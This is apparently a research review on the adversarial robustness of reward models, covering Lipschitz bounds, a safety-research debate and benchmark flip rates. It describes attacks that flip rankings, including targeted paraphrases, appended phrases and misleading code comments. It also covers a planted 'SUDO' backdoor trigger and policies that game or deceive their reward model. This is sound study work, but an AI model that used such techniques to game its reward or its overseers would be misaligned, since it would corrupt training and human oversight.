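# Adversarial robustness of reward models and preference classifiers to small input changes

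## Reward models, preference classifiers and what counts as a small change

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models train reward models on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. The scores then stand in for human judgement while the language model trains further. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two more uses: choosing data for fine-tuning and ranking candidate answers before a user sees one. All of these uses assume that the score reflects the content of an answer. That assumption fails if a typo or a synonym can change the score as much as a factual error does. Research on the robustness of reward models examines when and how badly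 it fails.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Second, they collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model, now called the "policy", writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The optimiser usually also penalises the policy for drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want and a policy can learn to score higher without getting any better.

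Human comparisons are expensive, so language models now make many of the comparisons instead. Zhong and colleagues trace this practice to an assistant that Bai and colleagues built in 2022. Its reward model learned helpfulness from human labels and harmlessness from a language model's labels.

A comparison records which answer won but gives no score to either. The bridge from wins to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that item i beats item j with probability equal to i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Reward modelling writes each strength as the exponential of a score. For a prompt x, a preferred answer a, another answer b and a scoring function s, the formula becomes

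P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = s(x, a) − s(x, b).

The quantity m is the score gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that a wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training minimises the average of −log P(a beats b) over all the comparisons. That loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0, 0.31 when it is 1, and 1.31 when it is −1, where the model has ranked the pair wrongly. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so training always favours a wider gap. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of success, is the share of pairs with m above zero, so it ignores how large the gap is.

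### Three ways to state a preference

The most common design is the scalar reward model, a language model with a small linear layer added to turn its internal representation of the last token (a word or a piece of one) into a score. The model scores each answer separately, given the prompt, and can be used as a preference classifier by comparing the scores of two answers. Because each answer gets one number, the scores rank all the answers to a prompt from worst to best. They therefore cannot represent the cyclic preferences that people sometimes have, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

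A pairwise classifier reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs a preference directly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses that output as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a wins and the probability that it loses. The Bradley–Terry score gap is the special case in which the log-odds equal the difference between two separate scores, so the log-odds can replace m for a pairwise classifier. Pairwise classifiers can represent cycles, but they need more computation, since fully ranking K answers takes on the order of K² comparisons, while a scalar model needs only K scores. Their output also depends on which answer comes first in the input. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output stays highly asymmetric. Swapping the two answers can therefore reverse a pairwise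 classifier's preference even though the swap doesn't change their meaning. It can't affect a scalar model, which scores each answer separately.

The remaining option is to use a language model as a judge, which receives instructions, the prompt and both answers, and writes a verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes off-the-shelf models that get such instructions without any special training from generative reward models, which write a free-text judgement before choosing an answer. One influential judging prompt, which Lambert reprints, tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which its writers evidently expected to affect the verdict.

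Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and a common way to get one from a generative reward model is to take the probability of the token that names the preferred answer. *RRC* (2026) compared this approach with the usual scalar reward model by training one of each on the same comparisons, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The generative model ranked answers much better but brought only marginal gains when its output served as the reward. A model that ranks answers well therefore doesn't necessarily produce good reward scores, and tests that measure only ranking will miss the difference.

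Some methods do not use a separate scorer. In direct preference optimisation, the policy learns directly from the comparisons, and its probabilities define an implicit reward.

### Meaning-preserving edits and preference flips

The idea of an adversarial example comes from work on image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues gave the name to an image that looks the same as a legitimate one but that the network misclassifies, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). More generally, an adversarial example is an input, found by search, that a model gets wrong but people would get right.

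Adversarial examples are harder to define for reward models because a single score is neither right nor wrong. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that accuracy is measured on pairs of answers, so an attack has to produce two answers that the reward model ranks one way and people rank the other. They train a language model to write bad answers that score highly, such as answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. These are adversarial examples, but they are not small changes to existing answers. The narrower question is what happens when someone slightly alters a pair that the reward model ranks correctly.

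*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which studies the problem with sparse autoencoders (tools that split a network's internal activity into separate features), gives a formal definition. Take a prompt x, a preferred answer a and another answer b, and an edit that turns them into x′, a′ and b′. The edit preserves meaning if the new answers keep the substance of the old ones and people prefer a to b before the edit and a′ to b′ after it. The reward model shows preference instability on this example if at least one such edit exists for which

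s(x, a) > s(x, b) and yet s(x′, a′) < s(x′, b′).

A preference flip occurs when an edit changes the sign of the score gap but not the human ranking. The formal definition counts only flips from a correct ranking to an incorrect one. An edit can also correct a wrong ranking, but that is luck, not evidence of robustness.

The definition compares rankings rather than raw scores because, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) explain in *reWordBench*, it is hard to make a perfectly neutral edit. For example, quotation marks around an answer don't change its meaning, but they are slightly bad style, so a reward model might reasonably lower the score a little. If both answers have quotation marks, both scores should drop and the ranking should stay the same.

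The main kinds of edit reword an answer or add text to it, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives examples of both. In one, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred answer suggests breathing exercises instead of alcohol, and the other says it's good that the user enjoys drinking. Lightly paraphrasing both answers reversed the model's preference. Another example asks about the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The preferred answer gained a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, the other gained a sentence calling it helpful and safe, and the model's ranking flipped again. This is a less clear case than the paraphrase, because a reader might reasonably trust an answer less once it carries a warning about itself, so the human ranking may have changed too. Nobody directly observes the true human preference in the definition, so the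 reliability of any count of flips depends on how likely the edits are to leave that preference unchanged.

In a third case, only the prompt changes. Adding the single token "SUDO" after a question about peach-growing states reversed a reward model's ranking of two unchanged answers. The model was trained on poisoned data containing that trigger, so the example demonstrates sabotage more than ordinary brittleness. Harmless prompt edits are easy to think of, though. Unlike an edit to one answer, a prompt edit can change both scores, because the prompt is part of both scored inputs.

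A reward model also needs to respond to small changes that alter meaning, since a model that gave every answer the same score would never flip but would be useless. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this ability, which it calls reward consistency. It paired prompts that look alike but mean different things, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and subtractive colour models, and checked whether the reward model matched each prompt with its own answer. A 7-billion-parameter model was right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 83% for people. Similar wording misled the model into treating different questions as alike, which is the reverse of a preference flip, where a change in wording misleads a model into treating the same content as different.

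### Random noise and the search for the worst case

A ranking is unstable if at least one permitted edit flips it. Testing with random typos estimates how often ordinary accidents flip a ranking, but a search can find an edit that flips it even when accidents almost never do. Brau and colleagues describe adversarial changes as easy to compute but unlikely to occur by chance unless they are large.

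Simple geometry explains much of the difference. Suppose a model's score is linear in its input, so that it rises fastest along one particular direction. A step along that direction has the largest effect for its length. A step of the same length in a random direction in d dimensions is mostly perpendicular to it, so its typical effect is smaller by a factor of about the square root of d, or 64 for d = 4,096. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds worst-case robustness by a factor proportional to the square root of d. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers and to the intermediate case where an attacker may search only some of the available directions. An attacker who may only swap synonyms is in a roughly similar position, able to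 choose among a limited set of changes.

A search over text edits needs a way to choose which words to change. The paraphrasing attack in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the numerical representation of each token in an answer. It has GPT-4o rewrite the text only at the most sensitive tokens, without changing the meaning, and repeats the procedure until the preference flips. By contrast, the edits in reWordBench are not tailored to a particular model, and Wu and colleagues expect that targeted edits would do more damage. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the edits were targeted.

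### The Lipschitz constant and the safe radius

The largest edit guaranteed to leave a ranking unchanged depends on the score gap and on how steep the scoring function can be. The Lipschitz constant L measures this steepness as the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. If L = 5, two inputs that are 0.1 apart have scores at most 0.5 apart.

The Lipschitz constant L depends on how the distance between inputs is measured. For text, one can use the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its tokens, but L then applies only to that distance. Brau and colleagues note that the standard attention layer, the core component of modern language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible numerical inputs. A finite L does exist over a bounded region of inputs, but it may be very large.

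Now take a pair with score gap m > 0, and an edit that moves each of the two scored inputs (prompt plus preferred answer, prompt plus other answer) by a distance of at most r. Each score can change by at most L times r. In the worst case the preferred answer loses Lr and the other gains Lr, so the gap shrinks by 2Lr. The new gap is at least m − 2Lr, and this stays positive as long as

r < m / (2L).

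That bound is the safe radius, within which no edit can flip the ranking. With m = 1 and L = 5, it is 0.1. An edit that moves each input by 0.08 can cut the gap to 0.2 at worst, so the ranking holds. An edit of 0.15 could cut the gap to −0.5 and flip the ranking, but it may not, since few edits push both scores in opposite directions at the maximum rate.

If the edit changes only one of the answers, the other answer's score stays the same, so the gap changes by at most Lr and the safe radius doubles to m/L, or 0.2 in the example.

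The argument adapts an older result about classifiers. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves that a classifier's prediction cannot change while the margin between its top score and the runner-up is at least √2 times L times the size of the perturbation. The factor is √2 because all the class scores come from a single input, and L limits their joint movement. For a scalar reward model the factor is 2, because the model scores two separate inputs, each of which can move the full distance r. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes the class margin, a difference between scores, from the input margin, the distance to the nearest input at which the decision changes. Here m is a class margin, and the safe radius is a guaranteed minimum for the input margin. The classifier result can be adapted to reward models because, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement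 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts it, reward modelling reduces to binary classification on the score gaps.

This kind of guarantee ensures only that the ranking stays the same within the neighbourhood. If the reward model ranks the original pair wrongly, it is also guaranteed to rank it wrongly throughout the neighbourhood.

### Why L means little without the score gap

Multiplying every score by ten changes neither the rankings nor which edits flip them. In the example, the gap grows from 1 to 10 and the Bradley–Terry probability rises from 73% to above 99.99%, so the model looks far more confident. But L also grows from 5 to 50, so the safe radius is 10/100, still 0.1. Someone comparing the two versions would wrongly conclude that the second is ten times as brittle if they looked only at L, or ten times as safe if they looked only at the gap.

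Lambert observes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) concludes that comparisons determine a reward function only up to an arbitrary constant shift. This shift can differ between prompts, because each comparison in the training data is between answers to the same prompt. Suppose rewording a prompt raises the scores of two answers from 2 and 1 to 7 and 6. Both scores rise by 5, so the ranking and the gap stay the same. But if the rewording moved each input by only 0.1, L must be at least 50, and the safe radius for this pair is 0.01 or less. The formula is still correct, but it allows for the scores to move in opposite directions, and here they moved together. A model can therefore have a large L even if its rankings rarely change, especially under prompt edits.

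A result about L therefore can't show by itself whether small input changes will cause flips. For example, the law of robustness is a theorem that gives a lower bound on L for models that fit noisy data very closely, but drawing conclusions about flips from it also requires measuring the gaps. Brau and colleagues likewise warn that a large margin is no evidence of robustness unless L is known and small. A reward model with L = 50 and a gap of 20 on some pair has a safe radius of 0.2 there, twice that of the model with L = 5 and a gap of 1, even though it is ten times as steep.

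## Four views on whether reward models can and must be robust

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build a reward model whose rankings survive small edits, and about whether preference training needs one. Some expect every learned scorer to remain exploitable. Others attribute the brittleness to too few parameters or flawed training data, and expect larger models or better data to fix it. Another view is that a brittle reward model does little harm as long as people keep correcting it. Much of this debate is about adversarial examples in general, which include high-scoring gibberish as well as edits that preserve meaning.

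### Exploitable by default

Adam Gleave, founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, made the pessimistic case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). He separates the main AI system, which acts in the world, from "helper" systems, such as reward models, that train or check it. Gleave's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task, and he knew of none that had withstood a well-resourced attack. He thought researchers had either already broken each defence or not yet tried hard to break it.

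Preference training makes matters worse because it pushes the policy towards any kind of answer the reward model overrates, so the policy acts as an adversary. It can do this without intending to cheat or being very capable. Gleave points out that many algorithms for finding adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they fool. He adds that reward models still give high scores to gibberish, which is why developers have to penalise drift from the starting model. New human labels can correct such errors, but the policy may find new ones faster than people can label them, or it may learn to write answers that fool the labellers too.

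Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the same pattern in a post that Willison (2024) reprints. He said developers can't run this kind of training for long before the language model learns to game the reward model.

In his essay, Gleave gives his subjective ratings of five approaches to training or checking an AI system, based on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

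| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI helps people judge work that is too complex for them alone) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (the system copies human examples) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (a model repeatedly learns to imitate what several copies of itself can do together) | High | Low | Medium |
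| Auditing tools (they check a system but do not train it) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning on a reward model and imitation learning get the same rating for ability but differ in incentive, because a system that copies human examples gains nothing from a scorer's mistakes. The drawback of imitation is that it limits performance to around the human level.

Gleave doubts that the weakness will disappear as systems become more capable, largely because of experiments with the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, he and his colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays far better than any human, and the attacker won more than 97% of the games. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts could learn the trick and carry it out unaided. The weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo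 trained to resist the attack. According to Gleave, the attacker needed less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The Go program KataGo should have been hard to attack, because it is trained solely to beat opponents and searches through possible continuations before it moves. A typical reward model has neither advantage, since it learns from a fixed set of comparisons and scores an answer in a single pass. In the comments on FAR.AI's post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, Gleave wrote that the experiments had led him to expect robustness to improve less with scale than he had previously thought. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Exploitable by Default*, he was not much reassured by the prospect of making Go programs very hard to attack, because people are giving general-purpose systems access to more and more things.

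Gleave estimated a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution), a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. He set a low bar for "solved", requiring only that attackers be unable, in practice, to cause a catastrophe.

He therefore prefers methods that tolerate faults in the helpers. He argued that researchers had already worked on robustness for a decade with modest progress, while few had worked on fault tolerance. One proposal is to cut the main system off from any helper that training doesn't need, so that the system can't probe that helper for errors. Another is to use several helpers of different kinds, so that an exploit has to work on all of them. For reward models in particular, he suggests periodically resetting the policy to an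 earlier checkpoint and training it again with the latest reward model. The reward model then only has to resist attacks that have already succeeded once. If the retrained policy is very different from the old one, that may also be a sign that the old one had found an exploit.

### Too few parameters

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, who proved the law of robustness, gave a more hopeful explanation of why image classifiers aren't robust. Under the law, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/p). A model with too few parameters for its data can't be smooth, however its developers train it. Bubeck and Sellke speculated that the networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had been too small.

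If the same is true of reward models, their brittleness is temporary. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and developers have many other reasons to build larger models. A shortage of parameters would also explain why a model can rank answers accurately and still be brittle, since accuracy may need far fewer parameters than smoothness does. Gleave cites a consistent result on image classifiers, in which deeper networks became more accurate under attack while their accuracy on ordinary images barely changed.

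However, a large model may be much steeper than the bound requires. Expecting size to solve the problem therefore also means assuming that training will find a smooth solution once one exists. In FAR.AI's experiments with language models, described in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), robustness improved clearly with size among models trained on adversarial examples, but size made little difference among models fine-tuned only on clean data. More parameters may thus make robustness possible without producing it. Applying Bubeck and Sellke's reading to reward models, which they did not discuss, is a further conjecture.

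### Spurious features in the preference data

Another view is that the problem comes from the training data. Comparisons record which answer won but not why, so a reward model learns any feature that helps predict the winner, whether or not people cared about it. Suppose answers with bullet points won 60% of their comparisons against answers without them, only because careful writers tended to use bullet points. If the model can't distinguish careful answers from bulleted ones, its training loss is lowest when bullet points add ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, to the score gap.

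If content alone gives the better answer a lead of 0.3 and only that answer has bullet points, the score gap is about 0.7. If someone reformats the pair so that only the worse answer has them, the gap becomes about −0.1, and the model prefers the worse answer even though only the layout has changed. A larger model might do no better, because bullet points predict the winner in the comparisons it learns from. Data in which they don't would help, as would a training objective that penalises the model when a change of layout moves its score.

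Bukharin and colleagues hold a view of this kind. Their method, Adv-RM, uses an attack to find bad answers that the reward model scores highly, then adds them to the model's training data. They report that preference training then becomes more stable and effective. Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, train reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer.

Gleave accepts that adversarial training helps but objects that models remain vulnerable even after developers have done as much of it as is practical. The two sides disagree partly because they apply different standards. A partial improvement is useful to a developer who wants a training run to last longer before the policy starts gaming the score, but it is much less reassuring to someone who expects a determined search for the remaining errors.

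### Accuracy near the current policy

Another view is that reward models have exploitable errors, but that these don't matter much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this to Gleave in the comments on the 2023 essay. He said a reward model only has to capture people's preferences among the answers that the current policy writes, rather than be right about every possible input. When the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, people see those answers and mark them down, and developers update the reward model. The drift penalty limits how far the policy can stray between rounds of labelling.

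On this account, poor robustness means poor sample efficiency, so developers need more human labels to reach a given quality. Greenblatt expected sample efficiency to keep improving, because larger models seemed to need fewer labels and companies had commercial reasons to improve it, provided that the policy could not fool the people who label its answers. Paul Christiano, who led early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, also treats sample efficiency as decisive. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that much past alignment work matters only if this method needs a prohibitive number of labels.

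Gleave agreed with much of this. Developers deploy the policy, not the reward model, so errors in the reward model do no harm if it has still produced a good policy. But he thought that training might need far more extra labels than this suggested. If each correction generalises to similar errors, the number of labels might grow linearly. If people have to correct most adversarial examples one by one, it might grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly. Deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason why the accidental adversarial training that happens during preference training would do better.

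He also described how a method that worked in 2023 could fail later. Preference training might need few labels while it mostly draws out abilities that the language model already has. Teaching a model to outperform people would take many more training steps, and collecting fresh labels for all of them would cost too much. Developers would therefore rely on the reward model, and the policy would learn to exploit it. Greenblatt replied that developers could avoid this by collecting labels throughout training. He also saw little danger in the failure, since a policy that games its reward model is mainly a worse product, and companies would notice early and want to fix it. He added that direct preference optimisation trains no separate reward model that a policy could attack. Gleave suspected that the problem had merely moved into the method's implicit reward.

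Gleave worried most about how being rewarded for bad behaviour would affect the policy. Later corrections might remove the behaviour, or they might train the policy to hide it better. He granted that a reward model needs to be robust only in the region the policy is likely to explore, but said existing models were not robust enough even there.

The two resumed the argument in the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*. By then Gleave mostly accepted that, for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the problem is one of sample efficiency. At worst, he wrote, the policy would bounce from one adversarial example to the next, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He still thought that the number of labels needed could be very large and might vary widely between tasks, with researchers mostly seeing the tasks on which the method succeeds.

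Gleave's other remaining objection was that Greenblatt's remedy depends on people recognising bad answers. Scalable oversight is meant for work that people can't judge unaided, so bad answers there may never be corrected. Gleave thought the best reply to this objection was that an overseer might learn to answer "I don't know" to adversarial examples, as it already must for inputs that are too hard for people, and the oversight procedure could then deal with both. That would require a reliable way to detect adversarial examples, which he thought was far from solved but probably easier than full robustness. The exchange ended without agreement.

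### Where the views part

The stakes depend partly on how often small edits flip a ranking. Gleave's argument requires only that a search can find exploits, however rare. Greenblatt's argument concerns the answers the policy actually writes. A reward model whose rankings almost never change under ordinary rewording could therefore be good enough for Greenblatt but not for Gleave.

Much of the evidence for pessimism comes from image classifiers and Go programs, and it may not apply to reward models. Gleave himself calls image classification a poor proxy for the advanced systems that concern him. He also notes that the best image defences can largely withstand changes too small to see, but fail against visible changes that wouldn't confuse a person. Nearly all edits to text are visible, so the progress on images may be less useful for text.

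Image research also shows that tests of robustness can easily mislead. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a defence published at a top computer security conference. The model was 92% accurate on clean images. Carlini changed one character to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%. He says researchers know more about evaluating image classifiers than about anything else in the field, which is a reason for caution about claims that a reward model is robust.

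If model size is what limits robustness, larger reward models should flip less often even when developers change nothing else. Gleave suggests comparing how quickly robustness and ordinary ability improve with scale, because if robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them will widen as models grow. Size alone has not been enough so far. Bukharin and colleagues found exploitable errors in Nemotron 340B, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Someone who thinks size is the limit could reply that robustness depends on the number of parameters relative to the amount and dimension of the data.

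Those who blame the training data must assume that robust training generalises to attacks that developers did not think to include. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs and found that they worked against known attacks, but that new kinds of attack still beat them. Similarly, a reward model that has learned to ignore bullet points may still be sensitive to another feature that nobody has tested.

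Finally, a flip matters to preference training only if it changes what the policy learns, and even then some errors would do little damage. Gleave imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs, and −10 for a crash. An attacker with stickers could waste the passengers' time, but crashing would still lose points. Gleave would be far more concerned about an error that affected whether an AI system lets people correct it.

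## How often small changes flip a preference

Small changes can leave a reward model's rankings almost untouched or reverse nearly all of them, depending on the edit and the model. The result also depends on whether the researchers made one fixed edit to each pair of answers or kept editing until the ranking flipped, and on which measure they used. The flip rate is the share of correctly ranked pairs that an edit turns wrong, whereas the drop in ranking accuracy is the share of all pairs that the edit turns wrong minus the share it corrects. Suppose a model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly, and an edit turns 15 of them wrong but corrects 3 of the other 10. Accuracy falls by only 12 points, although 18 rankings have changed and the flip rate is 15/90, or about 17%.

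### Early tests on small models

Shen and colleagues built Contrast Instructions, their test of reward consistency, from four collections of human preferences: Stack Exchange questions, translations, summaries and paraphrased tweets. They paired prompts that a separate language model rated as similar but not equivalent. The 54% result for a 7-billion-parameter model came from fixing the prompt and comparing two answers. When they fixed the answer and compared the two prompts it might belong to, the model was right 49% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Models don't learn this second skill in standard training, because every training comparison holds the prompt fixed. The human figures are rough, since they come from three of the researchers voting on 100 examples.

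The same reward models ranked about 76% of ordinary test pairs correctly, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. Fine-tuning on examples in the new format raised the fixed-prompt score to 64%, but raised ordinary accuracy by only one percentage point.

Shen and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to measuring preference flips, using published attacks on text classifiers, some of which alter characters while others swap words for synonyms. They added a simple attack of their own that repeatedly substitutes words in both answers. It keeps a change to the preferred answer only if that answer's score falls, keeps a change to the other answer only if its score rises, and stops when the ranking reverses.

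Accuracy fell as edits accumulated, for every model and on all four collections. Robustness increased with size across the four models, which ranged from 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. However, the models came from three families with different training data, so size was not the only difference between them. All four are also far weaker than the language models on which developers now build reward models.

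### Twenty-eight edits to one benchmark

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by editing the examples in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They tested seven scalar reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and three generative ones with 8 or 70 billion. All ten were among the top models on RewardBench in December 2024.

Nine of the 28 edits use fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the text, another adds a made-up Twitter handle, and another appends empty phrases such as "and true is true". Ten imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, and letters replaced with look-alike characters from other alphabets. The remaining nine target code, maths or safety questions.

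The table shows ranking accuracy before and after some of the edits for three models developed by Skywork. The starting accuracy varies because each edit applies to a different subset of the benchmark.

| Edit | 8B scalar model | 27B scalar model | 70B generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and answers | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
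| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in maths | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| "Bad" comments in both programs | 93% → 93% | 80% → 60% | 99% → 99% |
| "Bad" comments in the right program, "good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

None of the ten models lost more than 2 points from added quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, or made-up handles and links. Paraphrasing did much more damage, and swapping in look-alike characters, a change readers can't see, brought all three Skywork models within 13 points of chance. With typos in 30% of words, the 70-billion-parameter model lost only 2 points.

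RewardBench's maths section has a flaw that lets a model rank the pairs well by recognising their layout. Every correct answer puts its result in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts without changing the mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter scalar model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. The scores fell for correct answers and rose for wrong ones, as expected if the model was relying on layout. InternLM2, a 20-billion-parameter scalar model, did not depend on the layout, and its accuracy went from 94% to 95%.

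Misleading comments in code made most models prefer the incorrect program. Wu and colleagues added "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the incorrect one. Eight of the ten models then ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, and the lowest accuracy was 10%. Accuracy near 50% suggests that a model has lost the information it needs, but accuracy far below 50% means that something is steering it to the wrong answer. When both programs carried "# bad", accuracy fell by no more than 7 points for nine of the ten models, so the models were reacting to the praise and criticism in the comments rather than to the presence of extra text.

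Another edit added the incorrect program to the end of the correct one and the correct program to the end of the incorrect one, so both answers contained the same two programs in opposite orders. The added lines never run, because each original program already ends by returning a result. Accuracy fell below 50% for seven models, and to 15% or less for two of them. A model that gave most weight to the last lines would systematically choose the wrong answer.

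The scalar model with the highest accuracy before an edit lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. Developers who pick a reward model from a leaderboard may therefore not get the one that works best on messier text. But several of the leaders started within a point or two of each other, so even small effects could reorder them.

Edits sometimes raised accuracy. Adding the empty phrases to the inputs of one scalar model raised its accuracy from 71% to 83%. Wu and colleagues also found that edits with little effect on accuracy could change the scores greatly, which may matter when a policy trains on those scores.

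### Searching until the ranking flips

Unlike reWordBench, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports flip rates for edits that target a particular model. Its paraphrasing attack runs for up to 15 rounds, each covering the five most sensitive tokens in each answer. The attack that appends warnings and endorsements tries up to five pairs of phrases. Both attacks stop as soon as the ranking flips.

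The researchers attacked only pairs that the model had first ranked correctly. Their two test sets were 2,312 pairs from Anthropic's collection of human judgements about harmlessness, and pairs of true and false answers based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Of the four models, the one listed as "poisoned" has the planted "SUDO" trigger.

| Reward model | Test set | Ranked correctly at first | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by appended phrases |
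|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 8B | Harmlessness | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-V2 4B | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | Harmlessness | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned 7B | Harmlessness | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| Skywork-V2 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-V2 4B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver 7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
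| Poisoned 7B | TruthfulQA | 63.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

The models that initially ranked the fewest pairs correctly tended to have the highest flip rates, plausibly because their correct rankings rested on small score gaps, which are easy to reverse. The TruthfulQA figures need particular care because three of the models began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the attacks on them tested only a small and unusual subset of pairs. The labels are also less reliable than human judgements, because the researchers had language models write the false answers and labelled them false if an automatic measure found them too unlike a reference answer.

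The harmlessness results are easier to interpret, but they don't estimate how often a single paraphrase flips a ranking. If each round had an independent 3.5% chance of flipping a pair, 15 rounds would flip about 41% of pairs, the same as the rate for the larger Skywork model. Real rounds aren't independent, because each starts from the text the last one produced, but the calculation shows how much repeated attempts can raise the flip rate.

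The results also don't show the worst case. The attack specifies where GPT-4o should edit, but not which wording would lower one score or raise the other. An attack that chose among several rewrites by their scores would probably flip more pairs.

### Formatting and stock phrases

The success of the appended phrases suggests that some reward models respond to simple cues regardless of the rest of the answer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested such cues one at a time. For example, they collected answers containing bold text and made otherwise identical copies without the bold. They made 200 such pairs for each of six features and counted how often a model preferred the version with the feature. A model unaffected by the feature would prefer that version about 50% of the time.

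As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links or an affirmative tone over versions without them 76% to 90% of the time, depending on the feature. An 8-billion-parameter generative model from Skywork preferred bold text 99% of the time and emojis 97%. Scalar models were less uniform. ArmoRM chose bold text 98% of the time but was neutral about lists and chose links only 27% of the time. FsfairX chose emojis only 15% of the time.

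These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong it is. Since the two versions have the same content, even a tiny bonus for bold text would decide every comparison. To flip the ranking of two different answers, the bonus would have to exceed the score gap due to their content. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the worse answer, but they did not report how often this happens. The appended phrases in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* give some idea of how often a strong cue can flip a ranking, as they overcame the original gap in 27% to 76% of the harmlessness pairs.

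People may also like some formatting. In a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. In a set of judgements by GPT-4, the figures were 43% and 17%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of formatting, because the models that write better answers may also use more bold. Still, adding bold to one answer is less clearly a meaning-preserving edit than adding it to both.

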